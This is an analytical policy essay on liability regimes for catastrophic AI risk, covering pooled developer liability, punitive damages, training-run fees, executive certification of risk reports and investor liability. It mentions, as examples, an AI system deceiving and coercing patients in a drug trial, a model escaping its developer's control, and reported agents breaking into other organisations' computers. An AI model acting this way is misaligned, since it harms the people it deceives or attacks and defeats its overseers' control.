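Suppose a developer with $50 billion causes $150 billion of harm. It pays $50 billion and goes bankrupt, and the other developers owe the remaining $100 billion in proportion to how risky they are. If a formula gives four rivals weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they pay $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. The nuclear system instead divides the cost equally among all reactors of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so an operator pays as much for a safe reactor as for a dangerous one.

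Friedman's formula would use computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. These are hard to misstate, which is an advantage because a formula based on developers' own risk reports would reward them for understating risk. But they mostly measure a developer's size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before, although Friedman wants safer firms to owe less.

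The obvious objection to pooled liability is moral hazard, because people take more risks when someone else will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the other members of the pool pay only after the developer at fault has spent everything it has. The developer in the example loses its $50 billion with or without the pool, so the pool doesn't make it less careful. Only pressure from its rivals could make it more careful under the pool.

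Friedman is not sure that the law should always let the developer go bankrupt before the pool pays. A bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology and hire its staff. The pool could instead start paying above a fixed sum, above some percentage of what the developer could pay, or when an official decided that it should. If the pool started paying at $20 billion, the developer in the example would keep $30 billion and have less reason to be careful. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay, and cutting off the developer's government grants.

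Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists, because victims bear the losses that a bankrupt company can't pay. The pool would move those losses to companies that can act to reduce them, and if it made companies more reckless, they would watch each other more closely. This argument is persuasive if rivals can see what a developer is doing and have some way to stop it. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

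Pooling raises the limit on what victims can collect but doesn't remove it. In a comment on his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil estimated that sharing liability among several parties would multiply the largest harm they could pay for by less than ten. A large enough bill could also bankrupt the developers one after another. The Price-Anderson Act prevents this for nuclear operators by capping each reactor's share, but the cap leaves victims with less.

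The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), takes a narrower approach. It would let victims collect all their damages from any frontier developer that helped create the model that caused the harm, including one whose model another developer had modified. That developer could then try to recover part of the money from the others. Rivals that had nothing to do with the model would owe nothing. The bill would not cap damages, but victims could collect only what the developers that helped create the model owned.

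### Would rivals expose a false report?

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman argues that pooling liability would make developers monitor each other. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves $100 billion unpaid, and a rival would owe 30 percent of it. The rival's expected payment is $300 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to stop the disaster. If it can prove that the developer published a false risk report, and the regulator then withdraws the model, the rival avoids that expected payment and probably gains customers.

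If such monitoring raised the chance of detection from 10 to 20 percent, the assets needed to deter a lie worth $20 billion would fall from $200 billion to $100 billion.

Rivals would also have reasons to keep quiet. A developer that has understated its own risks may fear that a company it reports will expose it in return, and a scandal could bring stricter rules for everyone. A fine also leaves the reported developer with less money to pay victims. If the state fined the developer in the example $40 billion but left its model on the market, the other developers would owe $140 billion after a disaster instead of $100 billion. They would therefore want the regulator to stop the model without fining its developer.

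After a disaster, rivals would have a much stronger reason to stay silent. Under negligence, a memo proving that the developer had hidden a danger could make the developer liable, and a rival that had seen the memo would then owe $30 billion. Strict liability removes most of this problem. The law could also require developers to report such evidence at once, and increase the share of the damages owed by any developer that knew about a false report and said nothing.

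Companies in the nuclear industry can discipline each other, though they do so mostly in private. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, shares good practices and usually keeps its safety ratings confidential. In one exceptional case, after a utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. American utilities had little reason at the time to fear losing customers to each other. AI developers compete directly, so they would gain more by exposing a rival but would be less willing to let one inspect their models. If they pooled liability, they would probably warn each other more often than they would go to a regulator.

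### Charging for a catastrophe through smaller harms

Weil starts from harms that no court could make anyone pay for, because they would bankrupt the company and its insurers or destroy the legal system. He would charge for those risks earlier, when the same model causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue.

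These patients would receive punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. The formula in Weil (2024), *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

S is the punitive award. N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, as a reasonable person would have estimated it at the time from what the developer knew or should have known. CP is the compensation due to these victims, and CT is the total harm expected from the model that a court could compensate. EP measures how far precautions against this injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable harms.

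Suppose the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, a figure Weil used in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024). At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, N is $1 billion. The patients suffered $10 million of the $50 million of compensable harm the model was expected to cause, so their share is one-fifth. Precautions that halved their risk would also have halved the catastrophic risk, so EP is 1. The average is 0.5. Their punitive damages are therefore $1 billion × 1/5 × 2, or $400 million. The developer would owe the other $600 million to people it harmed in other ways.

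The award has to be much larger if the smaller harm was unlikely to happen before the catastrophe. Suppose the patients' injuries were the only smaller harm the model might do. The last column adds a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, with each of 8 billion lives valued at $10 million.

| Chance of the smaller harm | Award for the risk to a million people | Award with the extinction risk added |
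|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | $81 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $810 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $8.1 trillion |

The limit on what a developer can pay therefore matters again when warnings are rare or the risk is very large. Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the model has actually done, which would be easier but would produce an award of only $1 billion in every row of the middle column. A developer with a 10 percent chance of causing the smaller harm would then expect to pay $100 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion.

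American law would have to change a good deal before courts could make such awards. Courts can grant punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil thinks they could not drop that requirement for AI cases alone. They also have no precedent for basing punitive damages on a disaster that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and those in the example are 40 times the compensation. Weil considers legislation more likely to succeed than lawsuits, partly because a statute would warn companies in advance.

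In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that the awards would work even if they were legal, because smaller harms linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find, courts' estimates would vary widely, and developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Weil replies that juries only have to be roughly right on average. He adds that a jury needs to estimate how large the risk was, while a regulator writing safety rules also has to know how to reduce it.

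Weil concedes that developers might eliminate the warning incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer could train its model never to deceive patients in drug trials without fixing the cause of the deception. The formula is meant to discourage this by granting the largest awards for injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

A developer could also hide the incidents. In the example, reporting the patients' injuries would expose it to a $400 million award for $10 million of harm, so it would be willing to pay the patients several times their losses to settle in secret. The punishment for not reporting an incident would have to outweigh that incentive. The formula also gives the developer a reason to understate the risk in its reports. If it persuaded the court that the reasonable estimate had been 1 in 100,000, N would fall from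 $1 billion to $100 million, and an honest report of the higher risk would be evidence against the developer. Counting risks the developer should have known about gives it less reason to avoid testing, but a jury may struggle to decide what testing would have shown.

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. He thinks this would help with executives who don't believe in catastrophic risk, because they would have to persuade a more cautious insurer. But he told AXRP that policies currently cover only up to about $10 billion, so punitive damages would have to cover the risk of anything larger.

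### Fees for training a dangerous model

Trout proposes that the government promise to cover the damage from uninsurable AI disasters and charge developers a fee for each large training run. Like the tax Shavell suggested, the fee would equal the expected harm. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $10 billion. A developer with $50 billion could pay that, but one with $5 billion would have to abandon the model. That is the right result if the estimate is correct and the model's benefits are worth less than the fee.

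The fee would have to depend on the risk. The government once based nuclear operators' fees for a similar promise on the size of their reactors, which gave them no reason to run a reactor more safely. The federal fund for oil spills has the same fault because it relies on a fixed tax on each barrel. Weil objects that nobody can yet measure an AI model's risk before release. If regulators could, he argues, they could simply decide whether to allow the release.

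Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and paying them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30 percent say the risk is above 1 percent, but respondents predicted, on average, that only 20 percent would. Everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each expects to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. Nobody has to wait for a catastrophe or prove what a developer believed, which avoids the main difficulties with fines and scoring rules.

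But developers pay the fees, so they have a reason to understate the risk. If the fee depended only on the developer's own estimate, reporting 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would save it $9 billion. If the fee depended on the average of 100 respondents' estimates, the same lie would save it $90 million, and a large enough bonus might outweigh that. However, the developer's inside knowledge would also count for only one-hundredth of the estimate.

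Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. This removes the developer's reason to understate its own risk but gives it a reason to exaggerate the risk of its rivals' models. Most respondents would therefore be independent experts, and the government would reward whistleblowers and fine developers that coordinated their answers.

The fees would help pay for safety research, with a larger public contribution to projects that several developers supported. For example, if four developers each gave a project $1 million, the usual formula for this kind of funding would bring its total to $16 million, while a project with a single gift of $4 million would receive no extra money.

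The survey is weakest when only one developer knows about a danger. If the developer's researchers have found that a new model can escape their control, the independent experts will still base their answers on older models. A bonus for surprisingly common answers gives the developer little reason to tell the experts about the finding.

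## Personal certification of risk reports by executives

A developer's chief executive will probably learn of a worrying discovery within days, while outside experts may not hear about it for months. Under executive certification, the chief executive or another named officer would have to sign a statement that the company's risk report is true, and would be punished if they knew it was false. Officers have far less money than their companies, but they can also go to prison, lose their careers and be disgraced, and none of these losses is limited by how much money they have.

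### Why a person can be easier to deter than a company

Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion gains $20 billion by understating its risk, which raises the value of its shares by about 1.1 percent. An officer who owns $20 million of shares gains about $230,000. If the lie carries a 2 percent chance of conviction, the officer would be deterred by a conviction that meant losing the equivalent of about $11 million in money, freedom and reputation. At the same 2 percent chance, a court would have to take $1 trillion from the company to deter it.

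A founder who owned 2 percent of the company would gain $400 million from the lie, so the penalty on conviction would have to be equivalent to losing $20 billion to deter it. A court could in principle take most of that from the founder's $35 billion of shares. But after a catastrophe the shares might be worthless, and nearly all the deterrence would have to come from the threat of prison. Founders may also care more about winning the race than about money, which would make any fine less effective.

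In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993), Polinsky and Shavell examined when the state should punish employees as well as their company. A company that has to pay for the harm its employees cause will discipline them itself, so a penalty on the company is often enough. But there is a limit to how severely an employer can punish someone. Suppose an employee could avoid a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm by making an effort that is as burdensome to him as losing $10,000. Being fired for causing the harm would cost him $500,000, so his expected loss from carelessness is only $5,000 and he doesn't make the effort. If the state could also fine him $600,000, his expected loss would rise to $11,000 and he would make the effort. If he had only $200,000 in savings, a fine would not be enough, and the state would need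 the threat of prison.

In this argument the company wants its employees to be careful, but with risk reports it may want them to lie. Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, covered that situation in *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984). Kraakman thought the law should normally punish only the company, because managers dislike personal risk more than shareholders do and will either demand extra pay or become too cautious. He saw a case for punishing managers too when the company can't pay, when the penalties on it are too weak, or when its wrongdoing is too hard to detect. AI risk reporting has all three problems. No developer could pay for a pandemic, California's fine is $1 million, and a lie about a rare catastrophe may never come to light.

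A company could try to pay an officer to risk certifying a false report. If the officer regards conviction as a loss of $50 million, $1 million would compensate for a 2 percent chance of it, a small sum for a company that gains $20 billion. Such payments would defeat personal liability if they were easy to arrange, but the company can't put the deal in a contract, and the payment would be evidence of the crime. Some officers would refuse any amount, and one who accepted could later testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence.

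### What an officer would sign

The chief executive should sign the risk report because they can delay a release, and the officer in charge of safety testing should sign because they know the most about the results. The law could also require each testing team's leader to sign for that team's part. If five people had to sign, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of refusing to sign a false report, the chance that all five would sign it would be only 33 percent.

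**What they certify.** An officer could certify a number, a process or a belief.

- A number, such as a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, is close to useless on its own, because no court can find out the true probability.
- A process is easier to check. The officer might certify that the company ran every test in its safety framework on the model it is releasing, and that the report includes all the results. An inspector can compare this with the company's records. But a company can run every test and still draw a dishonest conclusion from them.
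- A belief is false if the officer didn't hold it. The difficulty is proving that, unless the officer wrote it down or told someone.

With the best certificate, the officer would probably certify two things: that the risk is, in their opinion, no higher than reported, and that the report includes every higher estimate the company's researchers have given to management. The second is a statement of fact, so if a researcher had sent the officer a memo putting the risk at 1 percent and the report left it out, the prosecutor would not need to prove what the officer believed about the risk.

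Whether an officer is liable for certifying a false risk report depends on what state of mind the law requires. Suppose the officer signed without opening a memo in their inbox that contained bad news. A law against knowing falsehoods would not cover this. A law against recklessness would cover it if the officer knew the memo probably contained bad news. A negligence rule would cover it if a reasonable officer would have read the memo. The state could also punish the officer for any false report, whatever the reason, but then even a careful officer could be punished for a subordinate's mistake.

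Prison seems right only for officers who certify a risk report they know is false. For recklessness, the law could ban the officer from running an AI developer and take back several years of bonuses and shares. Officers, like companies, would need much lighter penalties for correcting a false report before an investigation starts, because otherwise the threat of prison would give them a reason to keep lying.

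### Existing rules that put individuals at risk

The closest precedent is the certification of company accounts in the United States. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the energy company Enron, told Congress in 2002 that he hadn't known of any arrangements to hide its debts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer, partly to stop chief executives from using this excuse.

Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the systems that bring them important information, and certify that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving management.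 The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this section through civil cases.

Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

Britain has a broader rule for banks and other financial firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The 2013 law would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator before it had brought any cases.

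The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) makes it a crime for an internet company to knowingly or recklessly give false information to Ofcom, the communications regulator. When Ofcom requests information, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits the offence and the manager didn't take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager can go to prison for up to two years. This comes closest to what AI risk reports need, because the company names the responsible person before the regulator gets the answer.

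American food and drug law goes furthest in holding executives personally liable. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive who had the power to prevent a violation can be guilty of a minor crime without knowing about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in one of its warehouses. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an egg producer, Jack and Peter DeCoster, to three months in prison each after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors didn't claim that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

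| Rule | Who is at risk | What the state has to prove about the person | Most severe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | A false certificate, which the officer signs on the basis of their knowledge | Civil fine and a ban from running listed companies |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | The same two officers | Knowledge that the report did not comply | 20 years in prison if wilful |
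| UK Senior Managers Regime | Manager responsible for the area | Failure to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine and a ban from the industry |
| UK Online Safety Act | Senior manager named to Ofcom | Failure to take all reasonable steps | Two years in prison |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Any officer with the power to prevent the violation | Nothing about knowledge or intent | One year in prison for a first offence |

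Under a responsible officer rule for risk reports, officers would gain nothing by staying ignorant. But an officer who discovered that a report was false would be reluctant to admit it, since the discovery would be no defence. The Online Safety Act's test seems better for AI, because an officer who set up a good system for collecting bad news would not be liable even if a researcher had deceived everyone.

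### Evidence from bankers and company accounts

The best evidence that personal exposure changes how people run companies comes from a study of nineteenth-century bankers. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Shareholders in national banks could lose more than they had invested if the bank failed, and the managers were usually shareholders. Under older marriage law, much of what a wife owned became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. New state laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers running similar banks at the same time could therefore have different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

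Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital. They were more likely to keep renewing doubtful loans and to break lending rules, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest among bankers who had married relatively rich women, as expected if the protected money was the cause. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found no sign that the extra risk-taking had increased investment in the surrounding counties.

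Renewing a bad loan is a way of hiding a loss, so the study is some evidence about honesty as well as risk. But those bankers feared losing money, and their possible losses were large compared with what their small banks could gain. They also didn't have to sign a forecast of a disaster. The study is therefore much better evidence for personal liability in general than for certificates.

The evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies increasingly used accounting judgments to manipulate their profits until the law passed in 2002, and did so much less afterwards. But they more often changed the profits themselves, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives apparently switched to methods that didn't require a false statement.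 Scandals, new auditing rules and nervous investors may also have affected companies' behavior after the law passed, so the study can't isolate the effect of executives' certification.

A few weeks before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors hardly reacted when companies certified. Hirtle (2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that the shares of those that certified early rose. Banks are harder for outsiders to assess than most companies, so investors may learn more from a bank executive's signature. This is mildly encouraging for the use of certification at AI developers, which are even harder to assess than banks.

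Audit partners provide a cleaner test of signing. From 2009 the UK required the partner in charge of each audit to sign the report by name, where previously only the firm's name had appeared. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that signs of manipulated profits then fell, auditors qualified more reports, and audit fees rose. The partners were already legally responsible for their audits, so attaching their names seems to have made some difference by itself.

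A signature probably has little effect on honesty unless signing a false report has consequences. A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom, but the same researchers failed to replicate the result in 2020. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of fabricated data.

Executives can face serious consequences once the state brings a case. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, traced 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible for false accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the case, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and 28 percent had faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences averaging 4.3 years. But Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light.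 Multiplying that third by the 28 percent gives a chance of criminal punishment of about 9 percent, which is only a rough guide because the studies define fraud differently. The chance would surely be lower for a false risk estimate, since auditors can verify a company's finances but not its estimates of catastrophic risk.

In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed thought the Senior Managers Regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator.

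### The first prosecutions for false certificates

The first big test of the criminal penalty was HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, later said he at first refused to sign the new certificate in August 2002. He eventually signed it, but went to prosecutors a few months later and pleaded guilty. The certification requirement did not prevent the false reporting, although it seems to have helped expose it.

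All five of HealthSouth's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, and some testified against the chief executive, Richard Scrushy. A jury still acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts in 2005. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud without telling him, a defence that certification was supposed to weaken. In 2009 an Alabama judge ordered Scrushy to pay shareholders $2.9 billion in a civil case, far more than he owned. The defendant's assets limit what a personal money judgment can recover, as they do for a corporate one.

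Prosecutors have rarely relied on section 906 since. They usually charge ordinary securities or wire fraud, which requires similar evidence. If the section mainly works by persuading people like Smith to talk, counting convictions would understate its effect. But a penalty that prosecutors seldom use will frighten fewer officers each year.

### How a company could get round the signature

The most obvious way around personal certification is to keep the certifying officer ignorant. Researchers can learn not to put worrying estimates in writing, and managers can leave them out of their summaries. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that this applies only if a person believes a fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An officer who never asks will therefore usually escape liability.

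The process part of the certificate is the best answer to this problem. If the officer has to certify that the company asked each senior safety researcher for a written estimate, an inspector will have a set of estimates to read. If the company never asked, the officer will have signed a false statement of fact. Researchers might still shade their estimates to please their employer, but anyone who did would have a false written estimate to defend.

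Officers might also protect themselves by making the report useless. Someone who believes that the risk is 0.2 percent could report that it lies between 0.01 and 5 percent, and no memo could prove this false. Or they could exaggerate, because nobody goes to prison for overstating a danger. The company has a reason to limit exaggeration, since a regulator that reads of a 5 percent risk may block the model, and the company would lose the $20 billion that an understated report was meant to protect. Vagueness has no such drawback for the company unless the regulator responds to it. The regulator could base the required precautions on the highest figure in the range, so that an officer who reports up to 5 percent has to accept the precautions for 5 percent.

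A third danger is that the wrong person gets punished. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the aircraft's chief technical pilot. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. If AI law required only the head of safety to sign, a developer could give that title to someone with no power to delay a release. This is a strong reason to require the chief executive's signature too.

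Insurance and indemnity can reduce the financial penalty. Under Delaware law, a company can repay an officer's legal costs and fines if the officer acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. Liability policies for directors and officers usually pay for their defence and exclude deliberate fraud only once a court has found it, so the exclusion seldom applies because most cases settle first. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves.

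The UK's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the penalties it imposes on their employees and bans insurance against those penalties. AI legislators could copy both rules. Insurance cannot transfer a prison sentence to someone else, but a company can still pay for excellent lawyers and promise a loyal officer a job afterwards.

### Proving that a probability was a lie

Individuals go to prison for lying to regulators when the lie concerns something that can be measured. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who helped conceal this from American regulators, pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to seven years in prison. The deception could be proved because outsiders could test the cars and the software had no innocent explanation.

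Misleading estimates are harder to prosecute. When BP admitted obstructing Congress over the size of its 2010 oil leak, it accepted that a senior executive had given false information. Prosecutors charged David Rainey, a BP vice-president who had worked on the company's low estimate. The judge threw out the obstruction charge during the trial, and in 2015 the jury quickly acquitted Rainey of lying to investigators about how he had reached the figure. Scientists could at least measure the leak later, whereas a prosecutor who accused an AI executive of misreporting a 1 percent risk would have no later measurement to show the jury.

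The law can treat a statement of opinion as false. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a company's statement that it believed its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court held that such a statement is false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, but not merely because the opinion turns out to be wrong. The statement can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A developer that published an estimate of 0.1 percent and hid its own team's estimate of 1 percent would fit the second description well.

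Regulators can also act on weaker proof than prosecutors. In 2019 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, approved a letter to the Financial Conduct Authority that played down his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The regulator decided that Staley had been reckless about whether the letter was misleading. In 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior jobs in finance and set the fine at £1.1 million. Barclays had already withheld about £18 million of his pay and shares. The regulator didn't have to persuade a jury, and many emails contradicted the letter.

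For AI, a civil ban for reckless certification may therefore deter more lies than a long prison sentence for knowingly false certification. Suppose an officer would regard a ban as a $20 million loss and prison as a $100 million loss. If the chance of a ban is 5 percent and the chance of prison is 0.2 percent, the ban adds $1 million to the expected cost of lying and prison adds only $200,000. These chances are guesses, but the gap between them reflects the lower standard of proof in civil cases.

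### The perjury clause in California's SB 1047

An earlier version of SB 1047, which the California Senate passed, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying with the bill. The certificate would have covered the company's assessment of how its model could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards might fail. Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison.

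Investors and start-up founders objected that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their models. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, correctly replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not count. He still removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, leaving only civil penalties, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which replaced it in 2025, doesn't require any officer to swear to the risk report.

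Executives who knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to a federal agency already risk up to five years in prison under the general false-statements law. Certification would mainly help by identifying a responsible person. Dozens of people may write and edit a risk report, and without a signature each can blame someone else for a false statement.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Interest in punishing individuals revived in the autumn of 2026, after developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that they had introduced the bill. The next day, LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote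 only that they had announced plans to introduce it.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and it had not taken reasonable precautions against this. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

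Murphy clearly wants the bill to reach individuals. In the headline of his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, he tells developers to put safety first "or Face Prison Time", and 葉 reports that he warned executives could be jailed. But the descriptions of the bill refer to operators and developers, and most developers are companies. The existing hacking law applies to people as well as companies, so prosecutors could probably charge an executive who personally approved an agent's release while knowing what it would do. It is much less clear that they could charge an executive just for being in charge. That would depend on how the final text defines a developer, and the bill would need something like the responsible officer doctrine to make executives' liability certain.

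Such a prosecution would be very hard under current law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the current statute. But another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argued that after several incidents a company can no longer plausibly deny knowing what its agents can do. Legal experts quoted in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) expected a very high burden of proof in any criminal case.

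Intent is easier to prove for a false certificate than for a hack by an AI agent. Lawmakers wrote the intent requirement in hacking law with human hackers in mind, as the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out at a Senate hearing covered by Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). With a risk report, a human signs the certificate, so the prosecutor still has to prove what the signer knew but doesn't have to attribute an AI agent's conduct to the company.

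The bill does not deal with false reports, and it might make honest ones riskier to write. A risk report stating that a model can break into hospital networks would be strong evidence that the developer knew its agent could hack. The words "should have known" reduce this problem, because a developer that avoided finding out could be guilty too. Congress could reduce it further by barring prosecutors from using an honest risk report as evidence of guilt, as long as the developer had taken the precautions described in the report.

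### An investor's case for personal liability

In *Giorgos Tsetis*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, argues that executives should face personal consequences if they knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore their safety teams or hide problems from regulators. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal, and would not punish executives for every failure.

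Tsetis co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements and writes that his personal legal exposure there kept him awake. He claims that it made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist and ensured that bad news reached him early. American law treats supplements as food, so the responsible officer doctrine applied to his industry. His account suggests that executives who can't plead ignorance will look for problems, whereas critics of knowledge-based rules fear that executives will avoid learning about them. But this is one man's recollection, and a supplement maker can test its pills for contamination fairly cheaply.

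He also notes that the law can hold an AI executive personally liable for misstating revenue to investors, but not for many decisions that endanger the public.

### What Anthropic's officers must now certify

Securities law required Anthropic's chief executive, chief financial officer and most of its directors to sign the registration statement for its November 2026 share sale. If the statement contained a material falsehood, investors who bought the shares can sue the signers without proving that the signers knew about it. An individual signer can avoid liability by showing that he or she had investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

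As a listed company, Anthropic also has to file quarterly and annual reports, each with both Sarbanes-Oxley certificates attached. The first certificates should come no later than its annual report for 2026, which is due by the end of March 2027. In that first annual report, the officers can leave out the part about internal control over financial reporting, because the SEC gives newly listed companies time to set up their systems.

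The section 302 certificate covers the whole report, including the section on the company's risks. Officers who knew that this section contained a material lie about catastrophic risk would be signing a false certificate. The certificate doesn't cover the safety framework and model reports on Anthropic's website, or the confidential summaries it sends to California, unless the company makes them part of a securities filing. A false risk report on the website could still be securities fraud if an executive knowingly used it to mislead investors.

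Securities law protects investors, however, and limited liability spares them most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out a company whose shares are worth $1.75 trillion. The shareholders' expected loss is $17.5 billion. If the company reports the risk as 0.1 percent, it hides $15.75 billion of that loss, or 0.9 percent of the value of its shares. Accountants often use 5 percent as a rough first test of whether an error is material, although the SEC doesn't accept this as a safe harbour. A court that weighed the probability of the disaster against its size might well decide that 0.9 percent mattered to investors, but the figure would be the same whether the disaster killed a hundred people or a million.

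Forecasts have extra protection. Since 1995, investors have generally been unable to sue a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This protection doesn't apply to the documents for an initial public offering or to false statements about tests the company has already run. But it could cover much of what Anthropic publishes from now on about the chance of future disasters. An officer who wanted to understate that chance would therefore take less personal risk by making a vague prediction than by lying about a test result.

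## Liability for investors, parent companies and compute providers

The threat of prison can deter an executive, but an executive's savings would add very little to what the state or the victims could collect. The companies that own, finance and supply AI developers have far more money. Extended liability would require one of these companies to pay when the developer can't, which would give it a reason to check what the developer reports.

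### When a second payer leads to an honest report

Suppose a developer with $50 billion would gain $20 billion by understating its risk, and the state has a 10 percent chance of catching it. The developer can't pay more than $50 billion, so its expected fine is at most $5 billion. If a parent company with $300 billion owned all the developer's shares and had to pay any part of a fine that the developer couldn't, the state could set the fine at $250 billion. The expected penalty would be $25 billion, which is more than the gain. Since the parent would both receive the gain and pay the fine, it would want an honest report.

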